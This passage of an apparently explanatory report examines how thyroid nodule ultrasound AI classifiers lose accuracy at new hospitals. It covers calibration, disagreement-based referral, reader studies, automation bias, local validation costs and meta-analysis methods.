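The ensemble's error was about 0.01 on TN5000 and 0.19 on TN3K. The Chongqing network's error in Xi'an was about 0.11. On TN3K the ensemble mostly overestimated the risk, giving 58% of the images a probability of malignancy of at least 0.5 when 38% were malignant.

The referral rule produced these results with its limits unchanged:

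| | TN5000 (held-out images) | TN3K |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a radiologist | 52.9% | 83.7% (514 of 614) |
| Biopsy recommended | 39.9% | 15.3% (94) |
| No biopsy suggested | 7.2% | 1.0% (6) |
| Malignant, if biopsy recommended | 97.4% | 76.6% (72 of 94) |
| Benign, if no biopsy suggested | 98.3% | 100% (6 of 6) |

Under a looser limit that let 80% of the reserved images pass, the radiologist's share on TN5000 was only about 30%. Comparing this with the 84% on TN3K would exaggerate the rise, because the 84% was measured under the stricter limit.

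### A safety feature, or a tool that no longer works?

The extra referrals were arguably a success. With them, the ensemble cleared no cancers and recommended 22 biopsies of benign nodules, whereas without them it would have missed 42 cancers and raised 162 false alarms at the 0.5 threshold. The five networks disagreed more on unfamiliar images, and only 21% of TN3K images passed a disagreement limit meant to pass half. A hospital could notice such a jump in referrals within days, before any biopsy results came back, and switch the system off.

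But referring every nodule would also miss no cancers. Such a tool is meant to spare patients biopsies or save radiologists time, and this one cleared only 6 of 378 benign nodules. Six correct answers are also weak evidence of safety. Even if a third of the nodules the system clears were malignant, six cleared nodules would all be benign about 9% of the time.

The images that the system did not refer are more worrying. Referral by disagreement works only if the networks are right more often when they agree. Sadib and colleagues tested this by sorting the images from least to most disagreement and averaging the error rate among the retained images over every possible cut-off. On TN5000, sorting cut this average error by about two thirds, to 0.038 from 0.110 for a random order. On TN3K, the average was 0.260, only about a fifth below the roughly 0.33 expected from a random order, which is the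 ensemble's overall error rate.

This is probably because all five networks learned from the same images, so a misleading pattern in TN5000 would lead them all to the same wrong score. On TN5000 itself, ranking images by how close the average probability was to 0 or 1 gave a lower error (0.030) than ranking them by disagreement. The researchers still used mutual information, which measures disagreement, because they had set out to study disagreement.

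The referrals were therefore much more useful as a warning about the whole collection than as a guide to single images. Nearly one in four of the nodules that the system confidently recommended for biopsy were benign, compared with about one in forty on TN5000.

### How much of the fall comes from the datasets

The easiest difference to allow for is the malignancy rate, which was 71% in TN5000 and 38% in TN3K. That drop divides the odds of cancer by four, so a nodule that should be given a probability of 0.5 in TN5000 should be given 0.2 in TN3K, even if the ensemble reads both images equally well. This probably explains a good part of the calibration error. It explains less of the fall in the share of biopsy recommendations that were correct, which went from 97.4% to 76.6%, because the change in odds would lower it only to about 90%. The malignancy rate alone cannot explain the lower AUC,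 because AUC does not depend on it.

A more awkward problem is that Sadib and colleagues prepared the regions of interest differently in the two datasets. They stretched each TN5000 crop to a square, but they kept the proportions of the TN3K crops and filled the gaps with black bars, which the training images did not have. Preparing both sets the same way would have been easy. Because they did not, nobody can tell how much of the drop in accuracy came from the difference in preparation.

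The TN5000 figures may also be too high. The public files contain no patient identifiers, so the researchers had to split the collection by image rather than by patient, and some patients may appear in both the training and test sets. The curators had kept only one image of each view, which limits this overlap.

TN3K's images also seem to be harder to classify, even for networks trained on them. In *Prototype-Enhanced Multi-View Learning for Thyroid Nodule Ultrasound Classification*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained and tested five methods on each collection separately. Accuracy was 78 to 82% on TN3K and 85 to 87% on TN5000, a gap of about six points. Harder images might therefore account for roughly a third of the ensemble's 19-point fall in accuracy, from 86% to 67%. The comparison is rough because the networks trained on TN3K had fewer training images.

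Chen and colleagues designed a method to cope with changes of scanner and hospital, and in their abstract they report particular gains in tests across devices and domains. But each experiment they describe uses only one collection, so the experiments do not show whether the method would have helped here.

### Weak results elsewhere

Some networks are weak even at the hospital where they were trained. *Pathological diagnosis of thyroid nodules directly from ultrasonography* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes ThyUS2Path, a network that takes in all of a patient's images at once and learns how much weight to give each, so nobody has to mark which image shows the cancer. The researchers trained and tested five versions on 603 patients from a hospital in Jiaxing, in eastern China. The five versions had an average AUC of 0.745 on held-out patients and scored between 0.708 and 0.790 on a second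 group of 108 patients.

Hou and colleagues call the second group external but acknowledge that it came from the same hospital system, so by the stricter definition the test was internal. Accuracy did not clearly fall in that group, though the network was mediocre. With a threshold fixed in advance, sensitivity ranged from 47% to 83% and specificity from 58% to 94% across the five rounds of testing. If a threshold gives such inconsistent results within one hospital, there is little reason to expect it to hold at another.

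Other systems have done badly on outside data. *Beyond genomics*, a systematic review of tools for nodules with indeterminate biopsy results, describes a model by Keutgen and colleagues whose AUC dropped from 0.88 on internal data to 0.68 on external data. In the same review, the AIBx system classified only 51% of all nodules correctly in an external validation. *Application progress of artificial intelligence in managing thyroid disease* reports that AIBx missed 22% of cancers in a study of 413 nodules, compared with 6% for TI-RADS, though no nodule that both methods classified as benign proved malignant. Zhao and colleagues report that a network from Duke University had an AUC of 0.69 on an independent set of 378 nodules.

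The lowest figure comes from *Deep-Learning Algorithm for Indeterminate Thyroid Nodules* (2026), which compares a network's score with molecular testing. In 119 nodules, the score had an AUC of 0.56, with a confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.67, which includes chance performance (0.50). At the cut-off for TR5, the "highly suspicious" level, the network flagged 29% of the malignant nodules and 29% of the benign ones, so a positive result did not help tell them apart. However, these are unusually hard cases. Cancers that look obvious under the microscope are diagnosed at the first biopsy and never enter such a group, and these may often be the cancers that look obvious on ultrasound too.

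Researchers can also build a misleading pattern into the data by accident. *Development of Hybrid Deep Learning Systems* trained its networks on TN5000 plus 1,905 images from a second public source, added because TN5000 has so few benign nodules. The added images were all benign, so a network could classify 57% of the benign images correctly just by recognising where they came from. This would raise its score on a test set drawn from the same mixture.

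### What a hospital can repair with its own cases

A hospital that has nodules with known diagnoses can adjust a network without retraining it. Recalibration corrects the sum *z* that the network calculates just before it produces a score:

*z*′ = *az* + *b*

The number *b* moves all the probabilities up or down, and an *a* between 0 and 1 pulls overconfident ones towards the middle. The hospital picks the values that best fit its own cases. Correcting only for TN3K's lower malignancy rate would take a *b* of about −1.4, which turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.2. Sadib and colleagues applied a correction of this kind, called vector scaling, to each of the five networks. Fitted on only about 200 TN5000 images at a time, it cut the calibration error on other TN5000 images from about 0.03 to 0.01. They did not refit it on TN3K, because they wanted to test how the finished system would perform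 on a different dataset.

Recalibrating a single network in this way keeps the nodules in the same order as long as *a* is positive, so it cannot raise the AUC. In an ensemble, recalibrating each network separately can change the order slightly, but the networks still learn nothing new about what cancer looks like at the new hospital.

A local threshold cannot improve the ranking either, as in Weihai. If the scores of benign and malignant nodules again follow bell curves of equal width, specificity on TN3K should be 58% at the sensitivity the ensemble reached there, close to the actual 57%. On the same assumption, a hospital that wanted to catch 95% of cancers at an AUC of 0.787 would have a specificity of about 30%, flagging seven in ten benign nodules, compared with a specificity of about 71% at the original AUC of 0.94. Choosing the threshold for the best overall accuracy on TN3K would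 raise accuracy from 67% to about 73%, but the ensemble would then miss more than 40% of the cancers.

The hospital could also reset the disagreement limit so that half of its images pass again, without needing any diagnoses. Referrals would fall, but disagreement was a poor guide to errors on TN3K, so many of the additional images that passed would be misdiagnosed. Improving how images are ranked by disagreement takes further training, preferably on local images.

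Even the parts that a hospital can adjust may need more cases than it has. To be 95% confident that at least 98% of cleared nodules are benign, it would need 149 cleared nodules with no cancers among them. The ensemble cleared about 7% of TN5000, and at that rate the check would require roughly 2,000 nodules with known diagnoses. The original lower cut-off was probably based on fewer than 40 cleared images. A small clinic might need many years to collect enough cases, and if it bought a new scanner in the meantime, it might have to start again.

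## The case for a supervised aid, tested at each site before use

The TN3K results show how badly a network can perform when it is used alone. Guo and colleagues hold that AI should serve as an auxiliary reference for clinicians and not replace their judgement. If a radiologist makes the final decision, the network should be judged by whether the radiologist is right more often with it than without it. Even a network that misses 15% of cancers can meet that standard, provided it detects some that the radiologist would have missed and the radiologist overrules it on enough of the cancers it misses.

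The local test guards against failures that a radiologist reading one nodule at a time might not notice, such as a shift in all the scores. On this view, accuracy doesn't have to carry over to every hospital, because each hospital can check it before using the model. Such a test would almost certainly have kept the TN3K ensemble from being used. Its specificity was 57%, compared with the 87% its designers had seen, and even 100 benign nodules are enough to measure a specificity of 57% to within about 10 points.

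### How a doctor and a network can share the decision

The simplest arrangement uses the network as a second reader. The radiologist grades the nodule, looks at the network's score and decides whether to change the grade. Some systems also show a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the score. A wrong score could lead the radiologist to abandon a correct diagnosis.

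A hospital can instead set a rule in advance for combining the classifier's result with the radiologist's, as in the 208-hospital study, where the classifier could raise the radiologist's TI-RADS grade but not lower it. Compared with the radiologist alone, such a rule cannot lead to more missed cancers, but it can lead to more biopsies of benign nodules.

Rules that can lower a nodule's grade as well as raise it can add both missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies. Koios DS Thyroid, a commercial product, can adjust the American College of Radiology's score by a method its maker has not disclosed. *Real-Time AI-Based ACR TI-RADS Classification of Thyroid Nodules* (Wehmann, Freesmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports changes of −2 to +2 points. A solid, dark, smooth-edged nodule scores 4 points and qualifies for a biopsy at 1.5 cm. Adding 2 points makes no difference, since level TR4 covers 4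 to 6 points. Subtracting 2 moves the nodule to TR2, for which the College recommends no biopsy at any size.

In triage, the network's result determines which nodules go on to the next step. *Optimizing Thyroid Nodule Management With Artificial Intelligence* (2025) places triage just before FNA biopsy. The researchers ran a network on stored images of nodules that radiologists had already found suspicious enough to biopsy. It classified 82.8% correctly in one dataset, more than the average radiologist did. But existing practice would have sampled all of these nodules, including any cancer that the network cleared.

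All three arrangements work best when the doctor and the network make different mistakes. Suppose each catches 80% of cancers and clears 80% of benign nodules, and their errors are unrelated. If the hospital biopsies every nodule that either of them finds suspicious, sensitivity rises to 96% and specificity falls to 64%. If it biopsies only when both are suspicious, sensitivity falls to 64% and specificity rises to 96%.

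In practice, radiologists and networks miss many of the same cancers. *The clinical value of artificial intelligence in assisting junior radiologists* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared a commercial network with senior and junior radiologists on 2,296 nodules from three Chinese hospitals. Of 589 malignant nodules, the network missed 78 and the senior radiologists missed 89. Both missed the same 59, compared with about 12 expected if their errors were unrelated. The senior radiologists therefore caught only 19 of the 78 cancers the network missed.

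Some of that overlap is unavoidable, because some cancers look harmless to anyone. Some may also arise because the radiologists and the network judged the same still images, whereas a radiologist holding the probe can look again from another angle. Still, a supervisor who catches a quarter of the cancers the network misses is a much weaker safeguard than the phrase "the radiologist decides" implies.

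### What readers gained

In 2021, Sui Peng and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou published ThyNet, one of the best-known networks designed to assist radiologists. They trained it on 18,049 images from 8,339 patients and tested it on another 2,775 patients. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence Decision Aids to Reduce Workload and Enhance Efficiency* (Tong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites a rise in the radiologists' AUC from 0.837 to 0.875 when they used ThyNet.

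The result that attracted the most attention came from a simulation of biopsy decisions. According to *Application progress of artificial intelligence in managing thyroid disease*, assistance from ThyNet cut the share of nodules sent to biopsy from 61.9% to 35.2%, while missed malignancies fell from 18.9% to 17.0%. Sun Yat-sen University's *Progress in Precision Diagnosis and Treatment of Thyroid Cancer by AI* reports that combining ThyNet with the American TI-RADS cut the share of patients needing fine-needle aspiration from 87.7% to 53.4%, while the rate of missed cancer rose by 0.4%. The two accounts may describe different groups of patients or different rules. Both imply that about four in ten biopsies were avoidable, but they differ on whether missed cancers rose or fell, so the safest reading is that the number changed little.

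Later studies, including the AI-Thyroid one, tested other systems in much the same way. ThyGPT combines a network with a language model so that the radiologist can ask it about the image. *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and treatment of thyroid cancer* describes its test with six radiologists on 3,376 nodules. *AI benefits inexperienced readers for thyroid ultrasound* (Allegretto, 2025) reports a South Korean study of the product CadAI-T, in which eight people read 481 images. Four were board-certified radiologists, and the others were a surgeon, a first-year resident, a nurse and a radiographer.

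| System | Readers | AUC without help | AUC with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThyNet | Radiologists | 0.837 | 0.875 |
| AI-Thyroid | 4 trainees | 0.854 | 0.945 |
| AI-Thyroid | 2 faculty radiologists | 0.914 | 0.939 |
| ThyGPT | 3 junior and 3 senior radiologists | 0.805 | 0.908 |
| CadAI-T | 4 inexperienced readers | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| CadAI-T | 4 radiologists | 0.90 | 0.91 |

In the studies that reported inexperienced and expert readers separately, the inexperienced readers gained the most. The small rise in AUC among the CadAI-T radiologists could have been due to chance. Agreement between readers also improved from moderate to substantial in both AI-Thyroid groups. This is encouraging because radiologists often disagree about thyroid nodules, but readers can also agree because they all follow the same wrong score.

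These results complicate the case for giving the doctor the final decision, because less experienced readers did worse with the aid than the aid did alone. CadAI-T had an AUC of 0.903 by itself, well above the 0.84 that inexperienced readers reached with its help. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the network alone classified 91.7% of nodules correctly. Junior radiologists using it did slightly worse, at 89.5%, and seniors using it did slightly better, at 92.1%. The hospitals with the most to gain from the aid, those without senior radiologists, are therefore also the least able to supervise it.

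Most of these readers worked with a network from their own country. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosis of thyroid nodules using ultrasound images based on deep learning features*, instead trained their network on 1,051 public images from Algeria and used it at two hospitals in China. Two radiologists graded 541 nodules, then graded them again after seeing the network's score and heat map. The second time, they placed 233 of the 272 malignant nodules in the highest TI-RADS level, up from 199, and 196 of the 269 benign nodules in the two highest levels, down from 225. This is encouraging for a network trained on images from another country, but nearly three quarters of the benign nodules still had a grade at which a large enough nodule goes to biopsy.

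### Reading stored images is not practice

In these studies the doctors judged images that had already been taken and selected, with no patient waiting and no consequences if they were wrong. In at least the studies of CadAI-T, Lu and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues, they also read each nodule first without help and later with it, so part of the gain could come from looking twice. A control group that read everything twice without the network would have been an easy way to settle this.

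The biopsy figures are even further from practice. ThyGPT's assistance reduced the share of nodules recommended for FNA from 64.2% to 23.3%, but *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and treatment of thyroid cancer* points out that no patient avoided a biopsy as a result. The ThyGPT researchers were applying a management rule to old cases. In a clinic, a worried patient or a cautious surgeon may want the biopsy anyway.

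In reader studies on stored images, novices improved with several different systems, and supporters can fairly say that only such studies compare the same doctor's readings of the same nodule with and without the network. But in one of the few trials with live scanning, *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (2025), biopsy recommendations were no more accurate after students, novices and more experienced doctors saw the network's result. The gains on stored images are therefore a reason to run trials in clinics, but a weak basis for predicting how many biopsies a hospital will avoid.

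### When the advice is wrong

ThyNet's developers found that half of the radiologists changed their diagnosis when the network disagreed with them, according to Sun Yat-sen University. Pathology showed that about three quarters of these changes corrected an error and a quarter introduced one.

That is a good trade, but it depends on the network being right in most disagreements. If its accuracy falls at a new hospital until it is right in only half of them, and doctors defer to it as readily as before, the new errors cancel out the corrections. If it is right in fewer than half, the aid does harm. Doctors can prevent this only if they follow good advice more often than bad, and they have little basis for telling the two apart when the network shows just a number.

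In Xu and colleagues' study, junior radiologists with three to five years' experience reread the nodules after six months, this time with the network's classification of each as benign or malignant. This led them to correct 161 false alarms and 32 missed cancers, but also to raise 17 new false alarms and dismiss 14 cancers that they had caught the first time. Corrections outnumbered new mistakes by 193 to 31 overall, but by only 32 to 14 for cancers.

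Even that ratio may be too favourable. The juniors caught 483 of the 589 cancers both with and without help, so they must have lost one cancer for every one they gained. Misleading advice explains 14 of the 32 losses. In the other 18, the juniors may simply have changed their minds between readings, in which case some of the corrections were also due to chance. All of the measured benefit was in fewer false alarms. The labels are also open to doubt, because a committee of radiologists, not pathology, decided the diagnosis for 1,543 of the nodules. The network's maker, Demetics, is among the study's listed affiliations.

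A mammography experiment suggests how much over-reliance on AI could reduce radiologists' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To build trust, they made the first ten suggestions correct, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. According to the review, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

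*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* points out that nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment on people performing a live ultrasound scan. The effect may well be larger or smaller for thyroid nodules. The same review cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable, so telling staff to be careful is probably not enough.

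A hospital could require doctors to record their own grade before they see the model's score. It would then have a record of every change to compare later with pathology. The hospital could also withhold the score for the kinds of nodule where it seldom helps. Tong and colleagues tried this with ThyNet's model. Ten radiologists first read 1,754 images with and without the model to find out which kinds of nodule it helped with. It did not significantly help junior radiologists with cysts, sponge-like nodules or nodules under 5 mm. Senior radiologists also gained nothing on several textbook signs of cancer, such as a very dark or irregular nodule.

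Six other radiologists then read 300 new images twice, first with the network's advice on every image and four weeks later with advice only where it had proved useful. In the second reading, seniors had no advice on more than half of the images. Neither sensitivity nor specificity changed significantly. Total reading time fell by about 7% for seniors and rose by 3% for juniors. Seniors saved roughly one second per image, possibly because they had seen the images before. The more useful finding is that experts can ignore the network on many nodules with no measurable loss of accuracy, which reduces their exposure to misleading advice.

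### What a local test costs

To estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about this many malignant nodules:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

For an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of error of 5 points, the hospital needs 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 139, confirmed cancers. If 10% of its nodules are malignant, that means about 1,390 nodules with a confirmed diagnosis. Specificity is much easier to check because benign nodules are more common, and an expected specificity of 80% requires only 246 of them for the same margin. At the rate of confirmed cancer in the Stuttgart outpatient centre, finding 139 cancers would take about 13,000 patients.

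Showing that sensitivity is above a fixed minimum takes even more cases. Xu and colleagues wanted an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity exceeded 85% if its true value was 90%. The formula they used gives about 280 cancers, and they planned for 363 to allow for lost data.

Reading the images takes little time. At about 15 seconds per image, the pace of Tong and colleagues' readers, a doctor could read 1,390 images both with and without the network in about 12 hours. This would test the doctor and the network together, as the hospital intends to use them. Confirming the diagnoses takes much longer, particularly for benign nodules that need long follow-up. Wehmann and colleagues examined 276 nodules in Jena during a free trial of the Koios product that lasted about three months. After two years of follow-up, none had proved malignant, so they could not assess the product's accuracy.

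Supporters of local testing suggest that a hospital run the network on archived images of 139 cancers and 246 benign nodules instead of collecting 1,390 consecutive cases. It can then calculate the predictive values using its own malignancy rate. This only partly solves the problem, because the archive contains mainly cancers that looked suspicious enough to investigate. It lacks those that looked harmless, which a network is also most likely to miss, so the measured sensitivity will probably be too high.

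Small hospitals could also pool their cases with neighbours that use the same scanners. This would give them enough cases to test the network, but it can hide a problem that affects only one hospital, such as a difference in how its operators scan. In the live-scanning trial, the network's accuracy on the same five patients ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe.

A hospital that can gather only 35 cancers could still run a cruder test and reject the network if it misses eight or more. If the network's true sensitivity is 90%, the hospital would wrongly reject it about 2% of the time. If sensitivity has fallen to 70%, the hospital would correctly reject it about 87% of the time. But a drop to 85%, roughly the sensitivity of the Tianjin network in Jilin and Weihai, would go undetected about six times in seven.

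## How large the fall in accuracy is, and what meta-analyses can say about it

Local testing would be less of a burden if a hospital knew roughly how much accuracy to expect to lose, but the loss varies widely between studies. AI-Thyroid's AUC fell by 0.017 at 24 other hospitals, while the AUC of the ensemble trained on TN5000 fell by about 0.15 on TN3K. Three meta-analyses of thyroid networks, each combining many studies into one estimate, came out between August and December 2025. All three report high average accuracy, but none measures the fall, and the averages don't show how much the results vary.

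### How researchers pool sensitivity and specificity

Each study supplies four counts: the cancers that the network caught and missed, and the benign nodules that it cleared and flagged. The researchers calculate sensitivity and specificity from these counts, then convert each percentage *p* to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

On the log-odds scale, a specificity of 84% becomes ln(0.84 / 0.16), or 1.66. The step from 90% to 95% is almost four times as long on this scale as the step from 50% to 55%. This makes sense because going from 90% to 95% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them.

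In the usual model, each study has its own true sensitivity and specificity, which follow a bell curve around an average on the log-odds scale. The observed figures differ from the true ones by chance, especially in small studies. Software finds the average and the spread (τ, the standard deviation of the true values) that best fit all the counts, then converts the average back to a percentage.

The joint model estimates sensitivity and specificity together, rather than averaging each separately, because changing the threshold raises one and lowers the other. It also estimates the correlation between them, which gives a summary curve. The area under this curve is the pooled AUC.

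### Three high averages

*Machine Learning for diagnosis of malignant thyroid nodules based on thyroid ultrasound*, published by Elisa Gatta and colleagues in December 2025, included only studies with an external dataset. The team read 211 papers in full and excluded 184, most of them for lack of such a dataset. The pooled estimate covers the 18 of the remaining 27 studies that reported true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

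Of the three meta-analyses, the one by Gatta and colleagues is the most relevant to a hospital that supplied no training data. But it excluded nodules with indeterminate biopsy results, where doctors most need help and where one network did little better than chance. The ensemble by Wei and colleagues and BETNET, a second network trained in Tianjin, were also both tested externally on 1,032 images (530 malignant, 502 benign) from 261 patients, almost certainly the same images from BinHai hospital. Gatta and colleagues pooled the two results as if they were independent, which makes the average look slightly more certain than it is.

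Gatta and colleagues also write that every study took place in Asia, but their list includes *A machine-learning algorithm for distinguishing malignant from benign indeterminate thyroid nodules* (Keutgen, Li and colleagues, 2022). That paper appears to be American, since Duke University includes it in a database of work by its own scholars. It also deals with indeterminate nodules, which the meta-analysis was supposed to exclude. It is absent from both subgroups that Gatta and colleagues analysed, so the pooled figures probably still describe only Asian hospitals.

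Keutgen and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.67 in cross-validation on the training data and 0.88 on an independent set of 19 nodules. The review *Beyond genomics* reverses the results, apparently by mistake, and reports a fall from 0.88 to 0.68. The study is not evidence of a fall in accuracy, though 19 nodules are far too few to show that the algorithm performed better on new cases.

The other two meta-analyses also accepted internal tests. *Diagnostic performance of ultrasound characteristics-based artificial intelligence models for thyroid nodules* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 28 studies and classed 16 of them as external. *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning for the Detection and Segmentation of Thyroid Nodules* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2025) pooled 26 studies of diagnosis.

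| | Gatta and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues | Ni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies pooled | 18 | 28 | 26 |
| Tests included | External only | External and internal | Mostly internal |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 87% (84–89%) | 89% (87–91%) | 91% (89–93%) |
| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 83% (79–86%) | 84% (80–88%) | 89% (86–91%) |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

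The first and last columns cover different networks and different patients, so the differences between them, 4 points of sensitivity and 6 of specificity, don't show how much accuracy a network loses at a new hospital. Ni and colleagues included two studies of CT scans, and nearly half of their results came from older methods without deep learning. They also treated 61 results from 26 studies as independent, so a study that tried several algorithms on the same patients counted several times. Among their 41 studies, they found only one, by Koh and colleagues, with external validation on data from several hospitals. Gatta and colleagues found 27 studies with external datasets over nearly the same period, so Ni and colleagues must have missed or excluded most of them.

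### From the average to the next hospital

Studies can differ because of chance or because accuracy really varies. I-squared (I²) estimates the share of the variation that chance does not explain. Its calculation starts with Cochran's Q, which adds up each study's squared distance from the average, with more weight for larger studies. If all *k* studies had the same true specificity, Q would be about *k* − 1. For the 28 studies in Zhan and colleagues' analysis that would be 27, but Q was 476.8:

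I² = (Q − (*k* − 1)) / Q = (476.8 − 27) / 476.8 = 94%

I² was 77% for sensitivity in one meta-analysis, and Ni and colleagues report an I² of 97% for sensitivity and 99% for specificity in another. By convention, anything above 75% is high. But I² is the share of the variation between studies that is due to real differences rather than chance, so it can be high even when those differences are small. If every study had a million patients, a real spread of 2 points would give an I² close to 100%. The size of the spread has to be read from the study results. In the counts listed by Zhan and colleagues, sensitivity ranges from 78% to 96% and specificity from 52% to 95%.

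Different thresholds could have produced such a spread, but then the studies with the lowest specificity would tend to have the highest sensitivity. Zhan and colleagues tested for this pattern and found no significant sign of it. They conclude in their abstract that there was "no significant heterogeneity", but this result only makes it less likely that thresholds were the main cause of the spread.

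A confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average. A hospital about to use a network needs a prediction interval, the range in which the result of the next similar study will probably fall. Zhan and colleagues don't give one, but their counts are enough to calculate a rough prediction interval for specificity. The average specificity is 1.66 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error (SE) of about 0.15, and the spread between studies (τ) is about 0.7.

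Confidence interval: 1.66 ± 1.96 × SE, or 80% to 88%

Prediction interval: 1.66 ± 2.06 × √(τ² + SE²), or 55% to 96%

In a clinic with 900 benign nodules, the confidence interval corresponds to between 108 and 180 false alarms, and the prediction interval to between 36 and 405. With 405 false alarms, the network would hardly be worth using. More studies would narrow the confidence interval by shrinking the standard error, but the prediction interval would stay wide because τ reflects real variation and would stay about the same.

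Gatta et al. and Ni et al. planned to draw prediction regions on their graphs, but both quote only confidence intervals with their main results. Researchers in other fields sometimes report prediction intervals as well. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026), the average sensitivity in nine externally tested studies was 90%, with a confidence interval of 77 to 96%. The prediction interval was 32 to 99%, which is so wide that it excludes few plausible values.

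The 55 to 96% range covers many networks, so it applies to a hospital that knows only that it is getting a typical one. A hospital considering a particular network needs to know how that network's results vary from place to place.

### Why external tests look better than internal ones

Zhan and colleagues also compared external with internal tests, and found higher specificity in the external ones (87% versus 80%) and almost the same sensitivity (89% versus 90%). Taken literally, these figures mean that networks do slightly better on unfamiliar patients.

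The explanation is that the two groups contain different networks. When a study had both internal and external results, the researchers meant to use only the external one. The internal group was therefore supposed to contain only networks that had not been tested elsewhere in the same study, and many of these were probably weaker to begin with. Suppose three strong networks have a specificity of 92% at the hospital where they were trained and 87% elsewhere, while three weak networks have a specificity of 80% where they were trained and are not tested elsewhere. The external average is then 87% and the internal average 80%, even though specificity fell by 5 points for every network tested elsewhere.

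Two studies with very low specificity lower the internal average from about 84% to 80%. One tested a network at Duke University (52%) and the other a commercial product in Valladolid, Spain (55%). In each, only about one nodule in ten was malignant, a much lower share than in most of the other studies.

Zhan and colleagues also mislabel some results as internal or external. They classify the Valladolid study as internal, although it tested a company's product and the hospital almost certainly supplied none of the training data. They also classify BETNET as internal, but their counts for it add up to 1,032, the size of the external BinHai set. Their "external" counts for a Korean network by Kim and colleagues add up to 432, the size of its internal test set.

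The most important error concerns Wei and colleagues' ensemble, which Zhan and colleagues name as the best of all the systems. They based that choice on "external" counts in which the ensemble classified 937 of 1,000 images correctly. This is the 93.7% it reached when Wei and colleagues compared it with radiologists, using images from the hospitals that had supplied the training data. Moving these four studies to the right groups shrinks the gap in specificity from about 6 points to between 2 and 3, using simple averages on the log-odds scale. Five more of the 16 external tests come from studies that Zhan and colleagues themselves list as single-centre. At least one of these studies, from Nanjing, seems to have tested its system on later patients at the same hospital.

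Correct labels would still not make the comparison a measure of the fall, because the two groups would still contain different networks.

### The same network in both places

Measuring the fall in accuracy requires testing the same network at the hospital where it was trained and at other hospitals. *Ultrasound-based deep learning using the VGGNet model* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) pools 11 studies of one network design and lists both internal and external results for three networks. Two of these, BETNET and the network by Kim and colleagues, appear below with networks from the studies already described. Arrows run from the internal result to the external one.

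| Network | Outside test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (Tianjin) | Jilin, 154 patients | 0.947 → 0.912 | 93% → 84% | 86% → 87% |
| Li and colleagues (Tianjin) | Weihai, 1,420 patients | 0.947 → 0.908 | 93% → 85% | 86% → 88% |
| Wei and colleagues | BinHai, 1,032 images | 0.941 → 0.979 | 94% → 96% | 94% → 94% |
| BETNET | BinHai, 1,032 images | – | 93% → 95% | 85% → 90% |
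| Kim and colleagues, first result | 59 nodules | – | 92% → 79% | 73% → 77% |
| Kim and colleagues, second result | The same 59 nodules | – | 87% → 75% | 68% → 81% |
| AI-Thyroid | 24 hospitals, 4,820 patients | 0.939 → 0.922 | – | – |
| AI-Thyroid | Second set, 2,367 patients | 0.939 → 0.938 | – | – |
| Gui and colleagues (Chongqing) | Dazu, 156 lesions | 0.951 → 0.816 | 99% → 91% | 66% → 70% |
| Gui and colleagues (Chongqing) | Xi'an, 356 lesions | 0.951 → 0.871 | 99% → 90% | 66% → 59% |
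| Gui and colleagues (Chongqing) | Fuyang, 201 lesions | 0.951 → 0.837 | 99% → 86% | 66% → 59% |
| Sadib and colleagues | TN3K, 614 images | 0.94 → 0.787 | – | – |

The table omits the third network on the list, by Zhou and colleagues, because the meta-analyses report different numbers of nodules for its outside test. Zhu and colleagues report 963, and Zhan and colleagues report 105.

AUC fell by an average of 0.06 across the nine pairs, with changes ranging from a gain of 0.04 to a loss of 0.15. The losses that Koh and colleagues found at three other hospitals are within this range.

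Sensitivity fell by about 8 to 13 percentage points in seven of the nine tests that have figures for both the training hospital and the new one. The exceptions were the two tests at BinHai, where two different networks did better than at their training hospitals. This supports the suspicion that BinHai's nodules were easier to classify. Specificity rose in six of the nine tests. In five of those six, the network missed more cancers but raised fewer false alarms, which would happen if it gave lower scores at the new hospital. Lowering the threshold should recover some of the lost sensitivity, though probably only a little in Weihai.

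Chance also affects these figures considerably. Only 25 of the 59 nodules in the Korean outside test were cancers, so with a measured sensitivity of 79%, the true value could plausibly be between about 60% and 90%.

Reviews of radiology as a whole found falls of about the same size. *Radiology artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Judge and colleagues, 2022), a review known as RAISE, examined 535 deep-learning papers from 2015 to 2019. Only 169 included external validation, and 77 allowed a direct comparison with the internal result. Changes in performance ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, with an average loss of 6%, and in 60 of the 77 studies performance fell by no more than 10%. The close match with the thyroid average is partly luck, because RAISE covers several kinds of scan and several performance measures, including how well a network traces an outline, and the thyroid table is not a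 systematic sample.

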